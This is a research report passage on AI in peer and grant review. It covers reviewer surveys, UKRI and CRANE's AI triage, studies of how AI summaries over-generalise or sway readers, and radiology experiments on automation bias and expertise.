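Surveys of journal referees cover respondents' own behaviour, which the REF-AI survey mostly did not. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers worldwide in May and June 2025. According to its *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025), 53% of reviewers used AI tools, many of them to draft reports or summarise findings.

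The average varies widely by region. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), a summary by an American standards body, reports 77% for China, 46% for Europe and 31% for North America. The worldwide figure depends heavily on how many respondents came from each region, and a European funder should expect a figure nearer 46% than the worldwide 53%. NISO also reports 61% for early-career researchers. Frontiers' own release gives 87% for that group, but this seems to be the share who use AI for any purpose, including writing their own papers.

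Frontiers, the publisher that ran this survey, has an interest in the result. It describes its own journals as partly powered by AI, and in its release it urges publishers, funders and universities to realise AI's "untapped potential". This is no reason to think the 53% is false. But "uses AI tools" can cover anything from correcting a reviewer's English to having a chatbot write the whole report, and the single figure doesn't separate these uses.

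*How is AI used in peer review?* (Feetham-Walker, 2025) reports a survey of 348 researchers in the physical sciences by IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals. Of these researchers, 32% had used generative AI in peer review in some form, most commonly to improve grammar and flow. About 45 respondents (13%) had used it to summarise or digest the paper under review, and about seven (2%) had it write a review for them. Feetham-Walker was most concerned about the summaries, because referees usually have to keep manuscripts confidential and these respondents had uploaded them to a chatbot.

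In the same survey, 57% of respondents said they would be unhappy if a reviewer used AI to write the report on their own paper, and 19% disagreed. Fewer, 42%, would be unhappy if the reviewer used AI to augment the report. Feetham-Walker calls it a contradiction that the same researchers use AI as reviewers but object to it as authors.

The published figures don't establish that respondents hold reviewers of their own work to a stricter standard than they apply to themselves, though some probably do. Since 68% of respondents had not used AI in peer review, all of the 57% who objected could have been non-users. Even a referee who objects and uses AI may be consistent, if she polishes her sentences with a chatbot but would never let it judge a paper. To count the respondents who apply a double standard, IOP would have to report the answers of users and non-users separately, and match each kind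 of use with the same kind of objection.

The gap between Frontiers' 53% and IOP's 32% has several possible causes. IOP surveyed only physical scientists, and the two publishers may have worded their questions differently. IOP also bans generative AI from writing any part of a review, so its referees had a reason not to admit doing so. Wiley, another publisher, had found 12% in a 2024 survey. Feetham-Walker also cites an analysis of AI conferences by Liang and colleagues, which estimated that a chatbot had written or heavily altered 7–17% of the review text. That figure is not directly comparable with the share of people who admit to using one.

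Opinions in the IOP survey had become more divided. The share of respondents who expected generative AI to have a positive effect on peer review had risen to 41%, from 29% in 2024, while fewer were neutral. Women were somewhat more likely than men to expect a negative effect (41% against 35%). Junior researchers were more positive than senior ones (48% against 34%), which Feetham-Walker suggests might partly reflect their lack of experience with peer review. Funding panels tend to recruit established researchers, so their members may well be warier of AI than the average referee.

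Some respondents also believed that AI could check methods and reproducibility. Feetham-Walker replied that consumer chatbots couldn't do this yet, and she thought the belief showed misplaced confidence. Her reply soon became dated. Kim and colleagues later found that most of the best model's criticisms of published papers were correct, and the AAAI conference's reviewing system could run code. A referee who trusted a chatbot to check a methods section in 2025 was probably too trusting, but a referee who trusts a better tool as much might not be.

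### What the rules allow

Rules on AI affect both what assessors do and what they will admit to. Feetham-Walker writes that most publishers forbid referees to upload manuscripts to consumer chatbots or to have a chatbot evaluate a paper. Many let referees use AI to make a review clearer if they disclose this and take responsibility for the content.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for Britain's public research councils, has a policy on generative AI that covers applicants, assessors and UKRI itself. Earney summarises it as emphasising honesty, rigour, transparency and confidentiality. Under UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment*, if an applicant or assessor commits research misconduct through generative AI, UKRI may reject their own applications, bar them from applying again, possibly indefinitely, or remove them from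 a project it already funds.

Panel members are usually researchers who need grants themselves, so a ban on applying would hurt them. They would have little reason to admit breaking the rules on AI use, even in an anonymous survey. They might also think they were unlikely to be caught, since, as Feetham-Walker notes, AI-generated reviews remain hard to recognise.

The REF has been slower to set rules. In UKRI's *Use of generative AI in application preparation and assessment*, which announced UKRI's own policy, the REF's director, Rebecca Fairbairn, said her team would develop one for REF 2029 with the panels. Meanwhile, universities have set their own rules. The University of Liverpool's *Assessment, REF and KEF preparation* permits generative AI for editorial drafting and for modelling possible submissions, but not for any decision on research quality or what to submit. It tells staff to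 follow the final national guidance, which it dates to October 2026.

Liverpool's rule would exclude the AI scoring that some other universities practise. It is less clear how such a rule applies to AI summaries. An assessor who grades a paper after reading a chatbot's summary can truthfully say she made the decision herself, but the summary determined which parts of the paper she considered.

### Britain in 2026

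On 13 July 2026 UKRI promised to cut the time it takes to process grant applications by at least half by 2031. *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (Times Higher Education, 2026) lists AI among the means, along with changes to peer review and limits on demand. UKRI seems to have found the target daunting. Its chief executive, Ian Chapman, told MPs that the organisation had "gulped" when he set it (Salmon, *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, 2026).

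AI is also part of the reason UKRI needs to speed up. Some calls receive very high numbers of applications, and Salmon reports that people partly blame AI for making applications easier to write. He adds that money is tighter and that researchers are under more pressure to win certain grants. Assessors therefore have more to read and less time for each proposal, which tends to make automation bias worse.

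In September UKRI announced eight measures that it would bring together from October, most of them unrelated to AI tools. It will work with universities to manage demand for popular calls, give fewer short awards in areas of government priority, and interview applicants for riskier awards. It will make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants to a call review one another's proposals, and test letting its staff reject some applications before review.

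UKRI will explore AI-assisted assessment cautiously, starting with a retrospective trial comparing an AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions UKRI's panels made. No applicant can lose a grant through the trial. But it can only measure agreement with earlier panels, whose judgements were noisy. And since no assessor will see the AI's output before deciding, the trial can't show how far panel members would rely on it or whether they would catch its mistakes.

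UKRI's Metascience Unit, which studies how research funding works and will help run this trial, has also paid for a 12-month project at the Open University. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes four jobs that the researchers planned to give language models:

- screening out weak proposals
- acting as a third reviewer
- combining the human reviewers' opinions
- scoring single criteria, such as originality, with specialised AI agents

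The team has access to both funded and unfunded UKRI applications, which outsiders rarely get, and planned to use them to simulate panels. It aimed to give funders a blueprint by October 2026. Simulation can show whether a model's scores are consistent and how much reading it might save, but not how people react to those scores, unless the team shows them to real assessors.

While UKRI was planning tests on old applications, a network it funds had already used AI on live ones. The Cyber Security Research and Networking Environment (CRANE) is led by Oxford's computer science department and has £6 million from one of UKRI's councils, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* reported on 25 September 2026 that an AI tool had rejected half the applications to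 a CRANE call before any human assessor read them.

The call appears to be the one in CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, which offered up to about £580,000. Its suggested topics included "AI-augmented decision-making and human–AI collaboration". CRANE's *Call for Proposals* (2026) allowed each member to lead only one proposal. If that rule applied to this call, a member whose proposal the tool rejected could not lead another.

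Academics objected and directed much of their criticism at UKRI, which had just named the central role of human judgement as one of the principles behind its reforms. On 5 October, CRANE committed to redoing the review and reassessing all the applications, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

The people who ran the triage were academics too, in a field close to computer science, so the episode doesn't fit the idea that administrators impose AI on researchers who distrust it. It also shows how the design of a process can prevent a panel from overriding a tool's rejections. If a panel reads only the proposals a tool has passed, it can still turn down a bad one, but it can't rescue a good one that the tool rejected, because no member has seen it.

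The number of good proposals lost in such a cull depends on the tool. The best model that Thelwall and colleagues tested on British grant applications correlated at only 0.14 with individual panel members' rankings. If a tool that weak discarded the bottom half of its own ranking, and both sets of scores followed a bell curve, it would throw out about 40% of the proposals that a given panel member would have put in the top tenth, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A second panel member who discarded the bottom half of their own ranking would throw out about 24%, given the correlation of 0.38 that Thelwall and colleagues found between members.

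So human triage would also lose good proposals, though fewer. CRANE's tool may have been much better than the one in this calculation. This could have been checked beforehand by running the tool on proposals that people had already assessed, as UKRI now intends to do.

Interest in the reforms has outlasted the row over CRANE. In November, Salmon wrote that UKRI's changes were arguably the year's most consequential development for British researchers. He noted that the changes were a set of measures, some of them in development for a long time, and that an earlier government review of research bureaucracy had already urged funders to experiment with how people apply.

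### Stated distrust and actual use

In Britain, most respondents to one survey strongly opposed AI in research assessment while their universities were quietly using it. These findings can both be true, because the people using AI may not be the ones who object, or may be using it for different tasks, like the referees who use it to polish their prose. Some people probably also use tools they distrust because they have too much to read. Lee and See argued that workload can make people's use of a machine differ from their opinion of it.

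Surveys are reasonable evidence of what different groups think of AI. The REF-AI survey, for instance, would be a good guide to whether humanities scholars would accept an AI grade without protest, and the reaction to CRANE suggests that funders should take such opposition seriously. Surveys are weaker evidence of how many people use AI. Respondents have reason to hide their use where the rules forbid it, so the 2% of IOP's referees who admitted having AI write a review may be an underestimate. If the organisation running the survey is enthusiastic about AI, people who share its enthusiasm may also be more likely to reply.

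A funder could get better figures on AI use by logging what assessors do in its own software, though it would miss anyone who opened a chatbot in another window. Even complete logs wouldn't show how the AI's output affected an assessor's judgement unless they included the score she gave before seeing it.

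## What does an AI summary do to the judgement of the person who reads it?

An AI summary can change an assessor's judgement through what it leaves out, and it rarely prompts her to check the proposal because it gives no verdict to disagree with. When a tool recommends "do not fund" for a proposal she likes, she knows that her view differs from the recommendation and can go back to the text to see which is right.

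### A pilot study with eleven patients

Suppose a team applies for money to test a phone app that reminds people to take their blood-pressure tablets. The trial will collect enough data only if about 70% of patients keep using the app for six months. In the team's pilot study, 8 of 11 patients (73%) did so. The AI summary of the proposal states that "most patients in a pilot study kept using the app for six months".

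The summary's sentence is true, but with only 11 patients, the share who would keep using the app in a larger trial could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The same sentence would have been true if 145 of 200 patients had kept using it, but the range would then be about 66% to 79%. An assessor who sees "8 of 11" in the proposal might give the trial 3 out of 6 for feasibility, because the team can't yet know whether enough patients will stick with the app. If she reads only the summary, she might give it 5.

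The measures of reliance described earlier would miss this. The AI gave no score, so nobody can calculate the weight she put on its advice, and she hasn't accepted a false statement.

Readers sometimes notice an omission without seeing the source. Akpinar and colleagues asked readers with expertise in machine learning to judge research abstracts, showing them only the title and abstract, and many complained that an abstract gave no figures for its results. Similarly, an assessor who knows clinical trials would expect a sample size and might look for it if the summary left it out. Expertise helps less with facts peculiar to one proposal. If the three patients who gave up on the app were the oldest three, and the trial will recruit only people over 70, nothing in the summary would lead her to ask about their ages.

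An omission can also lower a score, for example if the summary mentions the 11 patients but not the team's plan to phone anyone who stops using the app. Applicants leave weaknesses out of their own abstracts too, so how much harm an AI summary does depends on what the assessor would otherwise have read. An AI summary of the full text gives her less information than the whole proposal, but it may leave her better informed than skimming the applicants' abstract would.

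### How often AI summaries go wrong

In a well-known early trial in January and February 2024, Amazon's cloud business tested a language model for Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), according to interest.co.nz. The model summarised public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Ten ASIC staff did the same task, and reviewers who hadn't been told about the AI scored both sets of summaries. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* reports that the human summaries scored 81% and the AI ones 47%, with the humans ahead on every criterion.

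The reviewers found that the AI summaries often missed emphasis, nuance and context, and sometimes contained wrong information. They thought the summaries might create extra work because somebody would have to check them. But the trial had only five reviewers, and *Crikey, humans better at something!* (2024) reports that three of them guessed they were reading AI text, so a dislike of AI could have affected their scores. iStart's *GenAI summarising may lead to more work* notes that ASIC also had little time to optimise the model. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, since AI models have become much better at most tasks since early 2024.

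It would be natural to assume that summaries have improved along with everything else. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, found otherwise for one kind of error, which is close to the one in the pilot study example. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the research abstracts and articles that the models had summarised, and checked whether the conclusions had become broader. They counted three kinds of broadening:

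- replacing a finding about particular people with a claim about a whole group ("the app helps patients" for "the app helped 8 of 11 patients")
- moving a result from the past tense to the present
- turning a finding into a recommendation

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. When ChatGPT-4o summarised the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries contained one, and 80 did when the prompt also told it to avoid inaccuracies. Other models showed the same tendency, and overall the request for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. An assessor who adds "be accurate" to her prompt may therefore feel more confident in a summary that is no more reliable.

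Meta's Llama 3.3 70B over-generalised in 69–73% of cases, while the summaries by three versions of Anthropic's Claude did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. Several newer models did worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with digests that experts had written for a medical publisher, and the AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the digests. That figure covers only OpenAI's models and DeepSeek, not the Claude models, which had done best on the abstracts.

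Peters and Chin-Yee use a strict criterion. They count changing "the drug was effective" to "the drug is effective" as an over-generalisation, though many readers would take the two sentences to mean the same thing. They judged only whether the conclusions went beyond the original, not whether the broader conclusions were justified.

The difference may matter more in a grant proposal than in a published paper, because the preliminary results are often small and the assessor has to decide how much they prove.

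Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025, so their percentages don't describe the tools that assessors use in late 2026. But their results show that a model's age and general ability are poor predictors of how faithfully it summarises. A funder could test its own tool with fairly little work by summarising past proposals that reported a pilot study and counting how many of the summaries include the sample size.

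### What a one-sided summary does to readers

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a summary leaves out one side of the evidence. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results describing benefits, four describing harms and four that were neutral. Most participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of those results, which the researchers had told GPT-4o to base only on the benefits or only on the harms. Everything in the summaries was already on the page.

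Participants then rated the product or practice on a six-point scale. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw a summary of benefits rated it 0.38 points higher on average, and those who saw a summary of harms rated it 0.40 points lower. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation. The summaries of harms also affected what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but the effects of the summaries of benefits on these were small enough to be due to chance.

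People changed their minds even though the opposing evidence was on the same page, and they spent about as long on the page as those who saw no summary. The summary selected one side, repeated that side's points and carried an AI label. The experiment can't separate these possible causes because nobody saw a balanced AI summary or a one-sided summary written by a person. If repetition was the main cause, a balanced summary would do little harm.

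The position of a summary also matters. A summary of harms lowered ratings by a further 0.26 points when it was at the top of the page instead of the middle. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, studied the effect of position more directly with 278 American adults, who rated a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and a pack of garbage bags. For each product, participants read the seller's description and gave a rating out of five. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews, rated the product again, and read four actual reviews before a final rating. The other half read the reviews before the summary. The researchers made positive and negative versions of each summary by reversing the judgements in one from Amazon.

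In the study's model, a summary shifted ratings by about 0.9 points when people saw it before the reviews and by about 0.4 when they saw it afterwards. The reviews had about the same effect whether people saw them first or second. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews. An assessor who reads the proposal first would therefore probably be harder to sway, but the summary wouldn't save her any reading.

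Negative summaries had much more influence than positive ones. When the summary came first, a negative one lowered the rating by about 1.5 points and a positive one raised it by only about 0.3, perhaps because the seller's description had already made people think well of the product, leaving little room for the rating to rise. Assessors also start from a favourable description, written by the applicants. So an AI summary that exaggerates a minor weakness may do more damage than one that omits a serious weakness.

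### Influence without trust

After each product, Wang and colleagues asked participants to rank the seller's description, the AI summary and the reviews by how helpful they had been. Participants ranked the AI summary above the reviews 15.6% of the time. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful even though their rating of the product had moved further after the summary. The reverse happened in about 5% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much AI summaries influence them.

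The 28% is probably too high. Someone might lower her rating after reading a negative summary, then read four reviews that make the same complaints and leave it there. She could reasonably say the reviews were more helpful, because they gave her grounds for believing the summary. But the measure attributes the whole change to the summary and counts her answer as mistaken. Wang and colleagues also hadn't planned this analysis in advance. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt assessors who report that an AI tool had no effect on them, as most respondents to the AAAI survey did.

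In Xu and colleagues' experiment, summaries of benefits had more effect on the attitudes of people who generally trusted AI, but summaries of harms lowered ratings by a similar amount whether or not people trusted it. Assessors therefore can't count on scepticism about AI to protect them from its influence, especially if the summary is critical of the proposal.

### When the readers are experts

The participants in both experiments were members of the public. Akpinar and colleagues studied 69 experts, all with a background in machine learning and most with a doctorate or working towards one. Each read several abstracts of machine-learning papers. Some were the originals, some were originals that a language model had edited, and some were written by the model alone from the full paper.

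When Akpinar and colleagues didn't reveal who had written an abstract, readers couldn't tell. Of 33 abstracts written entirely by the model, they recognised 3 and took 20 to be purely human work. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average trust in the human, edited and model-written abstracts was between 0.28 and 0.51, and none of these averages was reliably above zero. Readers who were told how each abstract had been written trusted all three kinds more, with averages of 0.83 for edited abstracts, 0.78 for human ones and 0.54 for model-written ones.

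The AI label didn't reduce trust, which is surprising because much earlier research found that such labels do. Akpinar and colleagues suggest that readers who don't know the source look for signs of AI instead of judging the content. They also suggest that the readers in their study, many of whom favoured disclosure, may have seen the label as a sign of integrity. If this is right, a funder that labels its summaries as AI-written shouldn't expect the label to make assessors more careful.

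The experiment doesn't show that the experts trusted the wrong abstracts. They didn't have the papers, so they couldn't check for errors or omissions, and nothing depended on their ratings. The experiment also used only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose abstracts may be easier or harder to trust than those of a leading model.

In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps researchers search for papers, summarise them and draft a literature review, and that requires the user to approve its work at several points. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 students, researchers and software professionals rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking. Twenty-two (35%) answered 4 or 5 out of 5, and 19 answered 1 or 2.

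Among the 40 participants who called themselves researchers, 30% gave a 4 or 5, compared with 43.5% of the other 23. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The data are compatible with researchers being far more cautious than the others, or slightly less cautious. "Researcher" is also a loose measure of expertise, because participants didn't need to have done a systematic review.

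A rating of 4 also doesn't prove that someone would skip the checks. Islam and colleagues didn't record whether participants opened the papers behind a summary. But their worry about compulsory approval is reasonable, since a user can give that approval with one click. The "human verification step" that the REF-AI report recommends would have the same weakness if it only asked panel members for a confirmation.

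### Would a panel be swayed?

The results from shoppers and web users would apply to panels only if assessors read a summary before the proposal and then did not read the proposal closely enough to correct their first impression. Heavy workloads make this likely for some assessors. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who see an AI summary above their search results are less likely to click on those results.

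The summary would also have to be slanted. In both experiments, the researchers deliberately made the summaries one-sided, and an ordinary summary of a proposal would seldom be so extreme. The tendency that Peters and Chin-Yee found would produce a milder slant, mostly by making preliminary results look firmer than they are.

Finally, assessors would have to be about as easy to influence as the participants, and there are reasons to think they are harder to influence. Xu and colleagues' participants spent under five minutes on the study and had no stake in the answer, whereas a panel member may have to defend her score to colleagues. She also knows the field, and in the experiment, people who knew more about the topic were less affected by summaries of benefits, although familiarity made no clear difference to how much summaries of harms changed their attitudes.

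If a slanted summary did shift assessors by a quarter of a standard deviation, that would be about 0.2 marks on the six-point scale of the EPSRC call that Thelwall and colleagues studied. Such a small shift wouldn't matter for most proposals, but it might for those close to the funding line, because every reviewer would be reading the same summary. Three reviewers who skim a proposal will tend to miss different things, so their errors partly cancel when the panel averages their scores. If all three instead read a summary that leaves out the size of the pilot, all three scores will be too high, and their agreement will make the panel more confident.

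Panels may also see AI summaries of the reviews, one of the uses the Open University project planned to test. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of social media threads made readers think polarised discussions were balanced. A summary that turned one very positive review and one very negative review into "reviewers had mixed views" would hide a dispute that the panel needs to settle.

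### Trials with real reviewers

No experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI summaries to some grant or peer reviewers and compared their scores with those of reviewers who had none. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) lists recent AI trials at academic venues, including AI feedback on referees' reports, AI reviews for authors and AI assistants for referees. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a large randomised trial at the machine-learning conference ICLR, in which 26.6% of the reviewers who received AI comments on their reviews revised them. Those reviewers had read the paper and written their opinion of it before they received the comments.

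The closest test took place at ICML 2026, another machine-learning conference, which received 24,661 papers. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, worked with the organisers to randomly assign some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One policy banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper.

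The policy made almost no difference to the outcome. Average scores differed by 0.01 and acceptance rates by half a percentage point. Reviewers' confidence was also about the same, but reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer. In a survey afterwards, understanding the paper was the second most common use of AI that reviewers reported (66.5%), after polishing their text (73.8%).

This is good evidence that letting expert reviewers use AI to understand papers doesn't make them harsher or more generous on average. It is weaker evidence that summaries don't affect their judgement, because some reviewers will have asked a chatbot to explain one equation rather than summarise the whole paper. Of the reviewers under the ban who answered the survey, 22.5% admitted to using AI anyway. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classed only 52.2% of the reviews under the ban as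 human-written, compared with 37.0% under the permissive policy. Such programs make mistakes, but the two groups may have differed in their use of AI much less than planned.

Individual scores could also change even if the average did not. If summaries made some papers look better by omitting their weaknesses and others look worse by omitting their strengths, the effects might cancel out in the average while more of the wrong papers were accepted.

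Both policies also expected reviewers to read the whole body of the paper, so those who used a summary should have had a chance to notice what it left out. An assessor whose funder provides summaries so that she can read less would not have that chance.

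## Does knowing the subject protect an assessor from wrong AI advice?

As many people expect, experts resist wrong AI advice better than novices in most experiments that compare the two groups. But in the two best-known experiments, both in radiology, even the specialists gave a wrong answer in about half the cases where the advice was wrong. A funder that gives its panels an imperfect tool may therefore not be able to rely on the specialists to correct it.

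### Why expertise might help, and why it might not

An expert can form her own view of a case to compare with the AI's, and she can recognise a false premise. Suppose an AI tool marks down a trial of a treatment for a rare disease because 60 patients are too few. A specialist might know that no earlier trial in that disease recruited more than 40 and dismiss the criticism, while a panel member from a neighbouring field might find it sensible. There is some evidence of this among doctors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2005 study in which less experienced physicians were more likely to revise their diagnoses when a decision-support system disagreed with them.

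However, knowledge protects an assessor only if she uses it. Someone reading her thirtieth proposal late at night may not check how many patients earlier trials recruited. AHRQ notes that clinicians may become less vigilant when a tool rarely makes mistakes, and miss the few it does make. Experts can become less vigilant too, and they may have the most opportunity to get used to a tool because they often handle the most cases. Clinicians may also scrutinise an output less when it reinforces what they already suspect, and an expert is more likely than a novice to suspect something before she sees the output.

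Expertise may help least with borderline proposals. A specialist may see good arguments on both sides and so have no strong view of her own to set against an AI's confident "do not fund". Deferring may then seem reasonable.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In the best-known test, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious the findings are. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

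| Radiologists | Number | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists did about equally well when the AI's suggestion was right, so a hospital could not have told them apart by their accuracy with a good tool. The very experienced group did better only when the tool was wrong. It got about twice as many of the wrongly labelled mammograms right as the other groups did, but it had only five members. The moderately experienced radiologists did little better on these mammograms than the inexperienced ones. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to the Radiological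 Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

The falls in the table probably overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because the radiologists never read the mammograms without a suggestion. Suppose an inexperienced radiologist would have got 50% right on her own. Right suggestions would then have raised her accuracy by about 30 points, and wrong ones would have lowered it by about 30, so wrong suggestions would have caused only half of the 60-point fall. Novices may therefore show a larger fall than experts partly because they gain more from right advice.

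Experience clearly helped radiologists resist suggestions that were too alarming. On the study's measure of how far they followed a suggested category that was too high, the inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0, the moderately experienced 2.4 and the very experienced 1.2. A false alarm at least gives an expert something to look for and reject. The equivalent on a panel would be an AI review that invents a flaw in the methods.

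*Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these percentages directly to practice, since the system was simulated and its error rate was high. Dratsch told RSNA that automation bias could become a concern in real clinics because mammography screening is repetitive and highly standardised.

### Specialists and other doctors

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared 138 radiologists with 127 internal and emergency medicine physicians, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight X-rays with advice that was wrong for two of them. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants saw it labelled as an AI's and others as an experienced radiologist's.

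Radiologists were about 40 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with right advice. For the other physicians the difference was about 38 points, so on this measure expertise gave no protection. The radiologists were still more accurate with either kind of advice. Among them, 28% diagnosed both wrongly advised cases correctly and 28% got both wrong, which implies that they were right in about 50% of those cases. Among the other physicians, 17% got both right and 42% got both wrong, which implies that they were right in about 38%.

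Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to the accuracy of their diagnoses. They were also better than the other physicians at recognising poor advice, rating wrong advice one point lower than right advice, compared with 0.4 points lower for the other physicians. Yet many radiologists still gave a wrong diagnosis.

Wrong advice greatly worsened performance on two X-rays with abnormalities behind the heart and at the top of the lungs, where doctors often miss them. On an easier X-ray, both groups did fairly well whether the advice was right or wrong. Gaube and colleagues suggest that doctors are at particular risk when they don't know about such blind spots or don't take the extra steps needed to check them. A reviewer faces a similar risk if the AI approves a budget with a mistake she can only find by comparing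 two annexes.

### Who gains from AI help

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, studied the slightly different question of which radiologists improve when they use AI. They had 140 radiologists estimate the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's estimates. The half who benefited most reduced their average error by 0.47 points on a 100-point scale, while the error of the other half rose by 0.36.

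Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools each failed to predict which radiologists would benefit from AI help. Yu and colleagues also combined the three in a statistical model, but the radiologists it predicted would gain more improved by 0.07 points, while the others improved by 0.09.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether weaker radiologists gained more from AI, as people often assume. They found no statistically significant link when they measured skill and improvement on different cases. A link did appear when they used the same cases for both, but it was largely a statistical artifact. A radiologist who makes unusually many mistakes in one set of readings will probably make fewer the next time, with or without AI. If the first set is used to measure both her skill and her improvement, she looks like a weak radiologist whom the AI has helped. A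 funder that picked out reviewers with unusual scores and then checked whether AI had "corrected" them would make the same mistake.

These results do not show that experts and novices are equally vulnerable to wrong advice. The AI was seldom badly wrong, with an error under 20 points in 176,130 of the readings that Yu and colleagues analysed and over 80 points in only 371. In those 371, the radiologists' own error rose by about 17 points on average. If novices gain more than experts from right advice but also lose more from wrong advice, the average gain could be the same for both groups.

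Reviews that pool many studies have the same limitation. In *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, AI assistance did not significantly improve how well junior or senior radiologists read three-dimensional breast scans. In *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, seniority alone did not significantly predict how well doctors performed with AI, but juniors did worse once the analysis adjusted for the type of scan. They may already have been worse at reading scans.

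### Later experiments

In two later experiments, wrong AI output had little effect on the most experienced group. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. In half the scans, the software had marked at least one healthy vessel as an aneurysm.

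Without the software, three inexperienced readers were certain that these vessels were healthy in 19 of 30 ratings. With it, they were certain in only 7. The figure fell from 18 to 14 for three moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for three neuroradiologists. Because each reader worked both with and without the AI, these changes reflect the software's influence better than a comparison of right and wrong advice does. The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the software, finding 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. All these figures are uncertain because each group had only three readers.

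Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up on a finding the AI had flagged, even if they doubted it, because of the legal consequences of ignoring it. Panel members might feel a milder version of this pressure if they had to explain every override to the funder, and could then go along with advice they could see was wrong.

One study is closer to grant review because its participants judged written reports instead of images. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (October 2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, which ChatGPT had written and two radiologists had checked. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk. For each case, some trainees saw a sensible estimate and others saw one that was wrong by at least 33 percentage points. The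 trainees then recommended what to do next, such as a biopsy or routine screening.

Ten early-stage trainees chose the right course of action 77.3% of the time when the AI gave a sensible estimate and 45.3% when it gave a wrong one. Ten advanced trainees, who had completed a placement in breast radiology, did so 90.7% and 89.3% of the time. The advanced trainees were also better at judging which estimates to believe. Their median confidence in the AI was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the early-stage trainees.

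The advanced trainees were in their fourth or fifth year, so this protection did not take decades to develop. But the wrong estimates may have been unusually easy to catch, because ChatGPT wrote the findings to fit a chosen diagnosis and the researchers then attached a risk estimate that contradicted them. Anyone who could interpret the findings had good reason to reject the estimate. Real proposals seldom support one verdict so clearly.

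*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) offers weaker evidence in the same direction. The study tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones (radiographers take X-rays) with an AI that was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. Where the AI was wrong, its output lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points and the qualified radiographers' by 4.3. Students also changed their minds more often. However, the difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant, each person judged only three examinations, and more than 40% of participants used a phone.

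Rosbach and colleagues studied only trained pathologists. The 28 participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct estimate at a rate of about 7%. This rate is far below the failure rates in the mammography and chest X-ray experiments, partly because it counts only cases where the pathologist had been right without the AI. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

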